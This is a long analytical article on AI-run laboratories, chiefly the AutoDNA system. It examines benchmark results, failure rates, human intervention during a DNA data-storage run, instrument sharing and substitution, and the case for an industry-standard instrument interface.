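ProtoPilot had an advantage in this comparison because its agents check their code against the rules of the robot's software as they write it, and revise what fails. The scoring used a similar check, which makes the score a less independent measure of ProtoPilot's ability. The result is still a reason for anyone building a laboratory to include such checks. Jiang and colleagues also designed the benchmark themselves.

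A larger test of ProtoPilot, on 294 tasks for a robot called AlphaTool, helps show how well a model does with an instrument maker's own commands, which the AutoDNA comparison left open. ProtoPilot passed 96.6 per cent of the tasks. The best general-purpose model passed 35.0 per cent, and GPT-5.5, another general-purpose model, passed 17.7 per cent. Yet GPT-5.5 scored 91.5 out of 100 for its use of the robot's commands and 98.3 for following the written procedure, compared with ProtoPilot's 94.1 for following the procedure.

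These scores are compatible because one bad command can make a whole program fail. If each command had a 95 per cent chance of being right, a program of 40 commands would be entirely right only about 13 per cent of the time. The models were mostly right about what to do and which commands to use, but a robot has to carry out every line. Newer models would presumably do better than these, which date from the first half of 2026. Even so, the result supports the general idea behind AutoDNA's design, that a capable model benefits from a layer of organised knowledge and checks between it and the machines. It isn't specific evidence for atomic services, because ProtoPilot's agents instead build up a library of written skills, such as how to lay out the robot's deck, and revise them after each attempt.

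ProtoPilot's skills carried over to other machines fairly well. On 34 tasks for each of four robots from different makers, its pass rate was between 85.3 and 91.2 per cent. The pass rate of a competing system, LabScript-AI, ranged from 8.8 to 55.9 per cent on the same robots, so a program generator that works with one maker's commands may fail most tasks with another's.

Jiang and colleagues reported their physical experiments separately, and several of the problems in those experiments were not caused by invalid code. ProtoPilot designed 16 altered versions of two genes for light-producing enzymes. Sequencing confirmed 15 of them. The other failed at the copying stage, yielding 4.8 nanograms of DNA per microlitre, while the rest yielded at least 160.

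In a later experiment, the system put newly assembled DNA into bacteria and spread them on plates containing ampicillin, an antibiotic that should kill any bacteria that have not taken up the DNA. Colonies grew even on the control plate, which should have stayed empty, and the other plates were too overgrown to pick out a single colony. ProtoPilot attributed the failure to inactive ampicillin and too much liquid on each plate. It wrote a new procedure with freshly made plates and less liquid. The second attempt worked, but because both things changed at once, the experiment does not show which had caused the problem. The growth on the control plate was still evidence of inactive ampicillin, which inspecting the code could not have revealed.

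### An oxygen leak in Google's furnace

A faulty machine can do more damage than a faulty reagent because it affects every run. Google faced this problem in 2026 when it connected Co-Scientist, a group of agents built on its Gemini models, to a furnace that grows very thin crystals by passing reactive gases over a hot surface. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, 2026) describes the aim as a safer way to make an MXene, a type of layered material a few atoms thick.

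The details come from *惊！AI开始亲自动手做实验了* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. Known recipes for growing this MXene in such a furnace use titanium tetrachloride, which is toxic and reacts with air. Co-Scientist proposed hexachloroethane instead, along with the amounts, gas flows and temperatures. It generated 272 candidate recipes. The researchers chose from the best of these, refined their choices over 25 rounds of experiments, and obtained a layered crystal that closely resembled the target.

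When the researchers tried to repeat the result, only 11.5 per cent of attempts succeeded. They traced most of the trouble to poor seals, which let oxygen into the furnace. After they cleaned the quartz tube, replaced the sealing rings and improved the maintenance routine, the success rate rose to 68 per cent. Both percentages come from 机器之心 and do not appear in the abstract of Google's paper. "Success" means getting the same layered crystal again. According to Schmidgall, further experiments still have to confirm its atomic structure.

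Maintenance raised the success rate from about one attempt in nine to two in three. 机器之心 reports that the main problem was not the AI's chemical reasoning, and another set of experiments in the same project provides some evidence that the control code was also sound. In those experiments, a Gemini model turned recipes for three thin semiconductors directly into machine code for a furnace of this kind, and all three grew on the first attempt.

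The failed runs would have passed a simulation check, because the simulated furnace would have reached each temperature and supplied each gas on schedule, in a tube modeled as airtight. Finding the leak required a measurement from the real furnace, such as an oxygen reading at the outlet or a test before each run of whether the tube held its pressure. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, warns that a type of failure that nobody measures stays invisible "regardless of how autonomous the platform is".

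AutoDNA is exposed to the same kind of trouble, as its equipment failures and the suspected clumping of its magnetic beads suggest.

### Telling a negative result from a failed run

An undetected fault is worse when agents use the results to decide what to try next. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) separates three outcomes that can look like a poor result. A properly run experiment may not produce the material, which is a scientific finding. A bad measurement, or a wrong reading of a good one, may make a conclusion unsound. Or the equipment may have failed, for instance because of a blocked line or a dropped sample. An optimising system that scores all three as low treats measurement errors and equipment failures as evidence against the conditions it tried. With a leaking furnace, it might keep adjusting the temperature to make up for a worn sealing ring. If the seals were bad during some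 of Google's 25 rounds, the team may have thrown away good recipes.

The second outcome occurs in well-run laboratories too. *AI for Science in Space* cites an autonomous materials laboratory that performed 353 experiments in 17 days. The laboratory's corrected publication reports 36 successes among 57 target materials. The machines had carried out the experiments, but the correction revised some of the conclusions drawn from the measurements, including which crystals the team believed it had made and how many were new.

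Checks during the experiment can separate these cases while there is still time to act. *PACE-SIMS* (2026) describes an agent that runs a secondary ion mass spectrometer, which fires ions at a surface and identifies the material knocked loose. The agent made 35 measurements in 8.1 hours and checked the quality of each one before going on. It rejected five and repeated them on areas of the sample that the plan had reserved for repeats. In one case repeating the measurement was not enough, so the agent called an operator, who realigned the ion source. The next attempt passed. The realignment added about two minutes to a normal measurement cycle, and the agent made the last 28 measurements without anyone intervening at the instrument.

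Some of those 35 measurements were of reference materials, which show whether the instrument has drifted. A nucleic acid test can use the same method by including one tube known to contain the target and one known not to. Wu and colleagues do not say whether any of their eight samples were such controls. They compared the automated results with a manual test, but a laboratory that has to repeat every test by hand has gained little from automation. With a known positive in each run, the Hardware Executor and Validator Agent could detect a failure such as an inactive enzyme or a thermal cycler that did not heat. If that tube stayed below 3,000 units, the agent would have reason to discard the run instead of reporting every sample as negative.

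## Moving samples between machines over thousands of operations

In the nucleic acid test, seven of the ten calls went to the robotic arm or the pipette, and three went to the machines that heated and measured the sample. Longer experiments probably have a similar balance, because something has to carry the sample to each of the many machines it visits.

### Arms and pipettes as services

Wu and colleagues connect AutoDNA's machines with robotic arms, which carry whole tubes, and pipettes, which transfer liquid from one tube to another. Together, the arms and pipettes can move a reagent between any two instruments.

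The laboratory needs both an arm and a pipette because some machines can't take a tube. The team used nanopore sequencing, which draws DNA strands through tiny pores and reads the bases from changes in an electric current. These sequencers usually take the sample as liquid through a small port. The arm can bring the tube close, but a pipette has to move the liquid into the port.

AutoDNA's code controls the arm and the pipette in the same way as any other instrument, so `robot.move_tube` and `robot.cap_tube` have the same form as `thermal_cycler.set_temp`. One line moves a tube from the heater to the magnetic rack, and changing the destination in that line moves it to the fluorometer instead.

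A single service for moving tubes saves more work as the laboratory grows. If an engineer wrote a separate routine for each pair of machines, 20 machines would need 190 routines, and adding another machine would require 20 more. With the single service, someone only has to record where the new machine is and how the arm should approach it.

The following sketch is an invented illustration of such a service:

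```python
def move_tube(self, tube, destination):
    """Carry a closed tube to a free place in a rack or instrument."""
    self.arm.pick_up(self.location[tube])
    self.arm.put_down(destination)
    self.location[tube] = destination
```

To move a tube, the program calls a function with the tube and its destination. The function looks up the tube's current location, has the arm carry it to the destination, and records the new location. The agent writing the experiment never has to deal with coordinates or grips.

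### Micrometres and microlitres

AutoDNA needs its micrometre-scale positioning partly because it handles such small volumes. The virus test uses 3 microlitres of activating solution, which would form a drop less than 2 millimetres across. A pipette tip that stops a millimetre too high may draw up air, and if one microlitre stays in the tip, the reaction loses a third of its activating solution.

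Washing during DNA synthesis has a smaller margin for error. A pipette tip too close to the magnetic beads can suck them up along with the DNA, and a tip too far away leaves old reagent behind. If each wash leaves a tenth of the liquid, two washes leave 1 per cent of the old reagent. Leftover enzyme and bases could add an unwanted base in the next cycle. In the preprint, such insertions made up only 0.25 per cent of the total, so the washing seems to have worked well.

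"Micrometre-scale" could mean 5 micrometres or 500. Wu and colleagues give no figure for the arms' accuracy and do not explain how they measured it. Accuracy to a tenth of a millimetre would usually be enough for a tube with an opening several millimetres wide.

Keeping an arm consistent over many trips is harder. If an arm is always 0.2 millimetres off, someone can correct the stored position once, but an arm that drifts by one micrometre on every trip will be a millimetre off after a thousand trips. A short test would not reveal this drift, but a week-long run might.

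### Knowing where each tube is

Most liquids in a molecular biology laboratory are clear, so a tube of finished DNA looks like a tube of water. The system can identify a tube's contents only from a record of which tube it is and what has already been done to it. One wrong entry in the executor's record of tube positions could cause an instrument to carry out a valid command on the wrong sample.

The sketch above updates the record without checking that the move succeeded. If the tube slips out of the gripper, the record will place it in an instrument that is actually empty, and the program will carry on. The simulation check doesn't catch this error because the simulation doesn't include dropped tubes.

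A gripper can confirm that it is holding something by measuring the gap between its fingers, a camera can check that the tube arrived, and a barcode can confirm which tube it is. Wu and colleagues describe tracking the instruments' status in real time, but they mention no sensor that confirms where a tube is. AutoDNA may well have one, because running for a week without one would be risky.

### Writing a sentence into DNA and reading it back

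The DNA storage run, the most complex application in the preprint, used all of this. The user asked the system to store the sentence "Intelligence is the ability to adapt to change", which the preprint attributes to Stephen Hawking, though the attribution is doubtful. Without its full stop, the sentence takes up 46 bytes, one per character.

The Experiment Planner Agent spread the text over 78 strands of eight bases each. In each strand, four bases are an index, three hold data and one is for error correction. The decoder needs the index to put the strands in order, because the finished strands are mixed together. Four bases allow 256 different indexes, enough for 78 strands.

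Each base can hold two bits because there are four possible bases, so 46 bytes need at least 184 data bases. The 78 strands have 234, and Wu and colleagues do not explain the difference. A rule against using the same base twice in a row, which is common in DNA storage, would account for it almost exactly, because it leaves only three choices at each position.

The table follows the preprint's diagram of the run.

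| Stage | What happens | Instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | The agent converts the text into 78 sequences | None |
| Synthesis | An enzyme builds the strands one base at a time | Pipette, robotic arm, heater-shaker, magnetic rack |
| Storage | A tube keeps the finished DNA cold | Refrigerator |
| End-tailing | An enzyme adds a known stretch of bases to the end of each strand | Pipette, robotic arm, heater |
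| Amplification | Another enzyme makes many copies | Pipette, robotic arm, thermal cycler |
| Purification | Magnetic beads separate the DNA from leftovers, and a measurement shows how much there is | Pipette, robotic arm, magnetic rack, fluorometer |
| Library preparation | Further reactions attach the pieces of DNA that the sequencer needs | Pipette, robotic arm, thermal cycler, heater, magnetic rack, fluorometer |
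| Sequencing | The sequencer reads the strands | Pipette, robotic arm, centrifuge, sequencer |
| Decoding | The agent converts the sequences back into text | None |

Keeping track of the tubes matters most during synthesis. The 78 strands need 624 base additions, and different strands need different bases in the same cycle. If the index comes first, as the preprint's diagram suggests, swapping two tubes after the fourth base would give each strand its own index and the other strand's data. Unless the error-correction base revealed the mistake, the decoder would put both pieces of text in the wrong place. A swap after synthesis would do no harm, because each strand would already carry its complete index.

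The later stages use a greater variety of machines than synthesis, which repeatedly moves a tube between the same few stations, following the archived procedure. For sequencing, the agents had to produce a new procedure and new code, and library preparation alone involves four machines besides the arm and pipette. These stages probably took far fewer steps than synthesis, but they better test whether agents can use the interface to write new routes between machines.

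Both versions report that the system recovered the text exactly, which is good evidence that it did not mix up tubes during synthesis or lose a strand. Exact recovery is weaker evidence about the quality of individual transfers, because the sequencer reads many copies of each strand. If about as many copies were complete as in the earlier synthesis experiment, the correct sequence would still stand out among the faulty ones.

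江 describes AutoDNA in this run as a production-line device for storing big data in DNA. The run stored 46 bytes in about eight and a half days, or roughly five characters a day. It showed that the laboratory could carry out the whole cycle, but it was far from practical data storage.

### Two sets of figures for the run

The published figures in this table come from 网易科技, and the times per step are simple divisions.

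| | Preprint, July 2025 | Published version, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware steps | 9,365 | 11,382 |
| Duration | 162.9 hours | About 203.5 hours |
| Strands | 78 | 78 |
| Instruments | 25 | More than 20 types |
| Average time per step | 63 seconds | 64 seconds |

The published run stored the same sentence in the same number of strands, but it took 2,017 more steps and about 40 more hours. Dividing the instruments' functions more finely would alone have added many steps but little time, so the longer duration suggests more physical work, such as an extra wash in each cycle or repeated operations. Waiting for supplies or repairs could also have added time. None of the reports on the published version explains the change.

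The instrument counts are also hard to reconcile. The preprint's diagram shows ten kinds of instrument, so its 25 instruments probably include several of the same kind, such as pipettes or heaters. More than 20 types would be over twice as many kinds. The team may have added machines, counted types more finely (for example, by treating two sizes of pipette as separate types), or counted every instrument in the laboratory instead of only those used in this run.

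### How reliable each step would have to be

A run of 11,382 operations can fail even if each one is very reliable. If each operation fails with probability p and failures are independent, the chance of completing n operations without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 50 per cent chance of completing all 11,382, p has to be about 0.00006, or one failure in 16,400 operations. At one failure in 10,000 operations, the chance falls to about 32 per cent, and at one in 1,000, it falls to about one in 88,000.

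A failure rate of one in 1,000 would rarely show up in a nucleic acid test with a few dozen steps. An engineer could run that test ten times without a failure and then have the storage run stop about 11 times.

Real failures are not independent, which changes the calculation. If someone stores the wrong position for a rack, the arm will miss it on every visit, and the team will probably notice within the first hour. Once that is fixed, a route that has worked 50 times is likely to work again. A worn gripper, however, fails more often as the week goes on. The successful run therefore doesn't prove that AutoDNA fails less than once in 16,400 steps, especially since the run could tolerate some bad transfers and people could help. The calculation mainly shows why a long run needs a way to recover from failures, such as retrying a step or pausing until someone arrives.

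### Why a step count measures length

A call that sets a temperature and a call that carries a tube across the laboratory each count as one step. Steps take about a minute on average, but sending a new temperature may take a second, while an incubation takes minutes and a sequencing run can take hours.

Most of the steps are probably repetitions. Dividing the preprint's 9,365 steps by the 624 base additions gives about 15 steps per base. This figure is rough because the total includes the sequencing stages and one pipetting call may serve several tubes. But it fits a short routine in which the system adds reagents, moves the tube, shakes it, washes the beads and starts again. A loop can produce thousands of these calls from a page of code. Storing a sentence twice as long would take nearly twice as many steps, but the agents would not have to do anything new.

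The count is also a poor measure of how much judgement the work requires. Shaking 78 tubes one after another takes 78 hardware steps and no thought, while deciding why a reaction failed might take an expert a day and involve no hardware steps.

The run's length still has some value as evidence, because the arms had to keep finding the tubes for a week or more and the record of where everything was had to stay correct. An hour-long demonstration could not establish either. Wu and colleagues do not report the figures readers would need to judge the run's difficulty, such as how many different services and routes it used, how many steps failed, and how many of those failures the system fixed without help.

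### What people did during the run

Wu and colleagues write that the storage run took place "without any manual intervention except for reagent replenishment". Elsewhere in the preprint they omit this exception, for example when they describe the whole workflow as operating "without human intervention".

Reports on the published version list more manual work. According to 网易科技, people periodically cleared experimental waste and restocked reagents and supplies when the system prompted them. VnExpress mentions replacing buffer solution and tubes and adding 108 pipette tips. That number looks too small for an experiment that constantly moves liquid, since it works out to one tip per 105 operations. The reporter may have meant 108 boxes. At the usual 96 tips a box, that would be 10,368 tips, which fits the length of the run much better.

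EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong's AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026) describes the human role as equipment maintenance, such as restocking reagents and labware. The few equipment failures that Turner mentions matter more, but he does not say which experiments they interrupted. If three happened during the storage run, the rate would be about one per 3,800 steps. That would be respectable for a complicated laboratory but much too high for an unattended run.

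Restocking is compatible with a fairly strong claim of autonomy, because a person who fills a bottle when prompted makes no decision about the experiment. But somebody had to be available for more than a week, possibly at night. If nobody responded, the experiment would have to stop until someone did, and an enzyme reaction cannot always be paused.

Equipment failures are different because someone has to work out what went wrong. If a robotic arm drops a tube, a person has to decide whether the sample is still usable, where to put it back and which step to resume from. The system's record then has to match what that person did. Such failures would best test AutoDNA's sample tracking, but the preprint does not mention any.

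Other automated systems also need this help. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) covers laboratories where robots and AI run experiments around the clock, in fields from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. As its title suggests, people still have to fix them.

The phrase "without human intervention" reasonably describes how AutoDNA's agents planned the storage run and controlled the instruments, but it is misleading as a description of the laboratory. An accurate account would report the hours people spent on supplies and on repairs separately, and would list each failure with the step at which it occurred. Another laboratory could then estimate how many staff it would need to keep a similar system running overnight.

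## Substituting and sharing instruments

When several experiments run in one laboratory, two of them will eventually need the same machine. One experiment can wait, or it can use a functionally equivalent instrument, meaning a different one that can also do the job the procedure needs. For example, a heater and a thermal cycler differ in price, but either can hold a tube at 37 °C for half an hour.

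Whether one instrument can replace another depends on the step as well as the machines. A heater can replace a thermal cycler for that half-hour step, but not for a reaction that cycles between three temperatures 30 times.

Manufacturers' commands don't show when two instruments can do the same job. For example, a heater might take the number 390 over a cable and a thermal cycler might take a file with a temperature schedule, but neither command indicates that the machine can keep tubes warm. Atomic services describe each machine by what it does, so a model reading the list of services can find every machine that can set a temperature.

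### The occupied heater

Wu and colleagues tested this with three users who submitted requests at the same time. One wanted poly(A) tailing, in which an enzyme adds a run of A bases to the ends of DNA strands. Another wanted a DNA library prepared for sequencing, and the third wanted a nucleic acid test.

The Program Developer Agent wrote the library preparation with a constant-temperature step in the heater, which the tailing experiment was already using. In the preprint's diagram, the Hardware Executor and Validator Agent pauses the program and reports the conflict when the attempt to move the tubes to the heater fails. The Program Developer Agent then rewrites the step for the thermal cycler, and the executor resumes the run, adding instructions to adjust the tubes.

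This is the only substitution in the preprint, and it was an easy one, since holding one temperature is the simplest thing a thermal cycler does. Wu and colleagues report how long the three experiments took, but not whether the library made in the thermal cycler was as good as one made in the heater.

### Writing code as if nobody else were there

The Program Developer Agent writes each program as if every instrument were available, without needing to know what other users are doing. The executor tracks which instruments are free, decides when each program runs and combines programs where it can, so the programs can still run when the laboratory is busy. It goes back to the Program Developer Agent only when the code has to change.

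Operating systems share a computer among programs in a similar way. A word processor and a music player are each written as if they had the processor to themselves, and the operating system runs each in turn for a few thousandths of a second. The idea would have come naturally to the team's computer scientists, whose laboratory specialises in parallel and distributed systems.

AutoDNA can share a heater between experiments only by letting one finish its step before the next begins, because a half-finished incubation can't be saved and resumed later the way an operating system saves and resumes a program. Yang and colleagues describe instruments as "not cleanly time-sliceable" because they often need exclusive access and take time to change from one job to the next. Some temperature-controlled plate readers, for example, need 12 hours to cool down between tests.

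Programs that share machines can also block each other. For example, one program may hold the robotic arm while it waits for the centrifuge, but another may need the arm to remove its sample from the centrifuge, so neither can continue. In *Optimal Resource Utilization for Autonomous Laboratory Orchestrators*, McDannald, Tisaranni and Joress (2026) prevent this on a robotic platform for making porous crystals at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Their software makes each program wait until its sample is ready, then reserve the machine, then reserve the arm. It releases the arm after every move. Wu and colleagues do not describe how AutoDNA avoids such blockages.

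### Merging programs on a multi-channel pipette

Programs can also share a machine at the same time if they need it for the same thing. In the first round of optimising DNA synthesis, AutoDNA's Experiment Planner Agent proposed two similar procedures, and the executor merged them into one run.

A multi-channel pipette draws up and releases liquid through a row of tips at once. The Program Developer Agent leaves the tubes' positions to the executor, so the executor can line up tubes from different programs and replace several transfers with one movement. If the code had contained fixed positions, the executor would have had to determine which ones it could safely change. Wu and colleagues also merged transfers in the later steps of each synthesis cycle, including washing and removing the chemical block.

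Merging works best when the programs differ in few ways. Programs with different washing buffers can still share a movement if the buffers are side by side, but programs with different incubation times must separate at the incubation step, or one sample will stay warm for too long. When programs share a movement, a badly placed rack could spoil every experiment in the batch.

The labware limits how many liquid transfers a pipette can make at once. *Optimization of robotic liquid handling as a capacitated vehicle routing problem* (Wu, Wang and Coley, 2025) describes work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a pipette that has eight separately controlled tips. All eight tips can reach one column of a 96-well plate at once, but only three fit a column of a 12-well plate. The wells of a 384-well plate are so close together that the tips can enter only every other one.

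Route-planning software can put a pipette's transfers in order by treating the pipette as a delivery van with room for eight parcels. This cut the time for randomly generated tasks by up to 37 per cent compared with a simple sorting rule. In a real materials project, three minutes of computing saved 61 minutes of pipetting. The method uses no language model, so a laboratory could get similar savings without AutoDNA's agents.

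### The two speed tests

In the synthesis test, the merged run took 398.7 minutes, while running the programs in sequence took 1,434.7. That is 3.60 times as fast.

The preprint's text mentions two procedures, but its diagram shows four programs merging into one. Four fits the result better, because merging cut the total time by more than half. Running two equally long programs together can at most halve the time, unless each program also handled several tubes one by one. If there were four equally long programs, each would have taken about 359 minutes alone, and the merged run took only 40 minutes longer than that.

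The gain was smaller in the test with three users, where the time fell from 472.7 minutes to 303.9, or 1.56 times as fast. In the table, each machine's minutes of use are its utilization (the share of the time it was in use) multiplied by the length of the run.

| Three users' experiments | Sequential | AutoDNA's scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 472.7 minutes | 303.9 minutes |
| Heater utilization | 55.0% | 79.0% |
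| Heater use | About 260 minutes | About 240 minutes |
| Thermal cycler utilization | 47.6% | 80.6% |
| Thermal cycler use | About 225 minutes | About 245 minutes |

The two machines together worked for about 485 minutes in both cases. Utilization rose because the same work fitted into a shorter run. About 20 minutes of that work, presumably the rewritten library step, moved from the heater to the thermal cycler.

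In their introduction, Wu and colleagues claim a threefold increase in throughput "in multi-user shared-resource scenarios", but their multi-user test does not support this. The threefold figure matches the synthesis test, in which one user's request led to several nearly identical programs. A laboratory with varied requests should expect an increase closer to 1.56-fold, though that figure comes from only one combination of three experiments.

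For the published version, EconoTimes reports a 3.2-fold speed-up from running protocols concurrently, and 网易科技 reports that the time fell to about a third. Neither gives the baseline or identifies the experiments, so the change from 3.60 to 3.2 could reflect a different test, a better baseline or a slower run.

### How much of the gain comes from the interface?

The synthesis test used a weak baseline, which ran four nearly identical syntheses one after another. A technician with a multi-channel pipette would do them together. The 3.60 figure therefore shows that the agents found an obvious saving without help, which is useful, but not that they scheduled the work better than a person or an ordinary program would.

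The baseline in the three-user test is less clear. The preprint's text describes it as "serial, queue-based execution", but the diagram's label is "Sequential execution when conflict happens", which suggests that the experiments ran side by side until two of them needed the same machine. The utilization figures fit this reading. They are 55.0 and 47.6 per cent, which add up to more than 100, so both machines must have been in use at once for at least 12 minutes. That would be unusual if only one experiment ran at a time.

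The substitution's contribution is also unclear. It moved only about 20 minutes of heating, while the whole run became 168.8 minutes shorter. A short step can delay many later ones, so the substitution may have saved much more than 20 minutes. But without it, the heater would have needed only about 260 minutes in total, less than the 303.9 minutes AutoDNA took. A good scheduler might therefore have found an equally fast order using the original machines, depending on which steps had to wait for others. A third run with the same scheduling but no substitutions would have shown how much time the substitution saved.

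Ordinary schedulers can also choose between machines. *Genetic Algorithm and Simulated Annealing for Flexible Job Shop Scheduling Problem* (Zhou, 2025) applies standard search methods to laboratory scheduling. In a flexible job shop, each operation can run on any of several machines, and the scheduler picks one. McDannald and colleagues use a general-purpose solver to assign each sample to a heater block for drying, among other tasks. The solver took about 28 seconds to schedule 16 syntheses, and 1.4 seconds to revise the plan when eight more samples arrived.

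The heater blocks are duplicates, but the solver could also choose between a heater and a thermal cycler if someone listed both as options. For a laboratory with 20 types of instrument, that list would be short. With AutoDNA's interface, people don't have to write this list or update it when a new machine arrives, which is convenient, especially when agents keep inventing new procedures. But most of the 3.60-fold gain probably came from ordinary batching, which the interface made easier to automate.

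### Where equivalence breaks down

A thermal cycler could hold the same temperature as the heater-shaker in AutoDNA's DNA synthesis, but it would not be an equivalent substitute because it normally does not shake the tubes. Shaking keeps the magnetic beads, and the DNA attached to them, suspended in the liquid. Without it, the beads would settle and the enzyme would reach fewer strands, yet the thermal cycler would still report that it had held the right temperature for the right time.

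A heater-shaker can replace a heater by not shaking, but a heater can't replace a heater-shaker when shaking is needed. "Equivalence" is therefore a slightly misleading word, because substitution often works in only one direction. An agent that records two such machines as equivalent will eventually swap them in the wrong direction.

Tube size causes a different problem. Thermal cyclers typically take thin-walled tubes of about 0.2 millilitres, while many heaters take tubes of 1.5 millilitres. If the sample is in a large tube, the pipette has to move it to a smaller one, which leaves a little behind, and the system has to update its records. A reaction of 500 microlitres would have to be split among at least three small tubes. The tube adjustment in the preprint's example may have involved such a transfer, or the arm may only have rearranged the tubes.

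Heating speed rules out most substitutions in the other direction. A common amplification method might go from 95 °C to 60, up to 72 and back to 95, a total of 70 degrees of heating and cooling per cycle. Over 30 cycles, these changes would take about 12 minutes in a thermal cycler that changes by 3 degrees a second, but seven hours in a heater that changes by 5 degrees a minute. For a single long incubation, the difference hardly matters unless the reaction is sensitive to how quickly it warms up.

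A machine with empty places may still be unavailable if all its samples must be at the same temperature. On the platform that McDannald and colleagues use, each heater block holds four samples at a single temperature. Many thermal cyclers have the same restriction, so one running a nucleic acid test at 39 °C can't accept a library that needs 20 °C. Substitution can also delay other work. In the preprint's earlier example, the nucleic acid test used the thermal cycler too, so sending the library there could have delayed the test.

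Measuring instruments are harder to exchange than heaters. Fluorescence units depend on the instrument, so a threshold of 3,000 on one fluorometer may correspond to 1,800 on another. Yang and colleagues note that the sensitivity of luminescence readers changes with the wavelength of the light, so results are comparable only with the right calibration. Even identical machines can give different readings. 上海科技 notes that contamination can make an instrument's parameters drift after long use.

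### Reactions that cannot wait

Some steps must start or stop on time. Itoh, Horinouchi and colleagues argue in *Optimal Scheduling for Laboratory Automation of Life Science Experiments with Time Constraints* that earlier scheduling methods paid too little attention to limits on the time between operations. These limits matter for live cells and unstable biological molecules. A schedule that minimises the total time can still ruin a sample if it leaves too long a wait between two steps.

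In an example from *StaggR*, a planning tool for laboratory work, a researcher preserves 12 samples of cells with formaldehyde for 15 minutes each. Too much or too little time distorts the result. Starting and stopping the treatment each take about five minutes per sample. If the researcher started all 12 in quick succession, several would be due to stop while the researcher was still busy with others, so the tool recommends starting them 14.5 minutes apart. An automated scheduler likewise has to reserve the arm and pipette for the end of a reaction before starting it.

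AutoDNA's heater example shows why it matters when a conflict is discovered. The conflict appeared when the system tried to move the tubes to the heater, and by then the pipette had probably mixed the enzyme with the sample. The mixture then had to wait while the agent rewrote the code. Wu and colleagues do not report how long this took. A minute would be harmless for many reactions, but the wait could have been much longer if the thermal cycler had also been occupied.

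McDannald and colleagues avoid the problem by preheating the block. Their system dispenses the chemicals only when the reaction can start within four minutes. AutoDNA could similarly reserve either the heater or the thermal cycler before mixing. According to 江, the scheduler in the published version keeps experiments within their timing and operating constraints, which may mean the team added such reservations.

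### What a safe substitution needs

The two services in the preprint's example, `set_temp` and `start`, are enough to suggest that a thermal cycler might replace a heater. They are not enough to establish that it can. The machine's description also has to include:

- the range and accuracy of its temperatures, and how fast it heats and cools
- whether it shakes, and at what speeds
- which tubes it accepts, and the smallest and largest volumes it heats properly
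- whether all its places share one temperature
- when someone last calibrated it.

The procedure has to state its needs in the same terms, because a complete description of the thermal cycler can't reveal that a particular reaction needs shaking. The following line is an invented illustration:

```python
incubate(celsius=37, minutes=30, volume_ul=50,
         tube="0.2 ml", shaking=False, max_wait_minutes=2)
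```

Software can compare each of these values with the description of every free machine. Yang and colleagues propose a similar system, which uses formal lists of each device's capabilities and the current state of the laboratory to determine where a delayed task can move. If a description lacks a value that the procedure requires, it is safest to wait for the original machine or ask a person. A language model may guess a plausible value instead, so ordinary code should make the final comparison.

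Stating the needs correctly is the harder part, because written procedures often name the machine their writers used. If a procedure specifies a heater-shaker at 300 revolutions per minute, the shaking may be essential, or the writers may have left it on out of habit. An agent that treats every such detail as a requirement will find few substitutes, but one that ignores these details will sometimes spoil a sample. For procedures that a laboratory runs often, someone can check whether a detail matters by splitting one sample between the named machine and the substitute and comparing the results.

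## One laboratory's interface and an industry standard

Software can match a procedure to a machine in this way only if both are described in the same terms. This is easy within AutoDNA, because the Program Developer Agent both describes the instruments and writes the code. Another laboratory might describe the same thermal cycler in different terms, and a program from Shanghai would then fail there.

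### Two meanings of "standardized"

AutoDNA's interface is standardized in that one laboratory describes all its machines in the same form. There is no sign that instrument makers and laboratories have agreed on it as an industry standard. Neither Wu and colleagues nor the press reports on the published version mention an instrument maker that supports atomic services or a second laboratory that uses them.

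The microplate, a plastic tray of small wells, is standardized in the second sense. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for connecting AI agents to instruments, gives the plate's agreed footprint as 127.76 by 85.48 millimetres. The well positions also follow a convention, so a plate can pass between pipetting robots, plate readers and centrifuges from different makers.

A private interface is easier to change than an agreed standard. If the team renamed the pipette's `move` function to `transfer`, as seems likely, somebody had to update the saved programs, which is a small job in one laboratory. If 200 laboratories had depended on `move`, the change would have broken programs that the team did not know about. Standards therefore change slowly, which is a drawback while a design is still improving.

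VnExpress reported that Milad Abolhasani praised how easily AutoDNA integrates equipment. His opinion carries some weight because he co-wrote a 2023 review of self-driving laboratories and did not build AutoDNA. But the team has not published how long each instrument took to connect, so "easily" is hard to check. His praise also concerns connecting many machines in one laboratory rather than setting an industry standard, and another laboratory might find the work much harder.

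### Zou's argument for an industry standard

According to 网易科技, James Zou concludes in a *Nature* commentary that agents and instruments need an industry-standard interface, because makers' interfaces differ and this makes procedures hard to move. Without a standard, every autonomous laboratory could become a custom engineering project.

The claim that laboratory instruments lack a common interface is well supported. Zhu and colleagues describe A-Lab, a materials laboratory in Berkeley that runs 28 devices of 16 types. Each type needed its own hand-written adapter, and the adapters use five different methods of communication. Anthropic reports that a microscope rig at the Janelia research campus in Virginia previously needed programs from seven manufacturers, with no shared interface.

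Procedures are hard to move between laboratories, but commands are only part of the reason. For example, when researchers grow thin crystals in a furnace, the same temperatures, gases and starting materials can produce completely different crystals in another furnace, according to 机器之心, because the chamber is a slightly different size or the gas flows differently. Researchers often spend weeks or months adjusting the recipe, and a shared command for setting the temperature would not spare them this work.

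Laboratories have collaborated without a complete standard. Zhu and colleagues cite a campaign in which laboratories in Toronto, Vancouver, Glasgow, Illinois and Fukuoka made and tested more than 1,000 candidate materials for organic lasers and identified 21 top performers. The campaign's software used an existing standard, SiLA 2, to control devices, but the sites still needed custom integration, so adopting one standard doesn't remove all the custom work.

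Zou's conclusion depends on how much work the laboratories would duplicate. Suppose 30 laboratories have different agent systems and all want to use the same 20 instruments. If each laboratory writes its own adapters, they need 600 adapters in total. With a shared interface, each system and each instrument needs only one connection, for a total of 50. Real laboratories don't all own the same machines, so the reduction would be smaller, but many own the same popular models.

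Laboratories can share an interface without waiting for instrument makers to agree on one. Ophyd, a software layer for X-ray research facilities, presents each device as a Python object, much as AutoDNA does. A companion program, Bluesky, uses those objects to run experiments. Zhu and colleagues report that 26 of the 28 experimental stations at Brookhaven National Laboratory's X-ray source use both programs, as do facilities elsewhere in the United States and in Canada and Britain.

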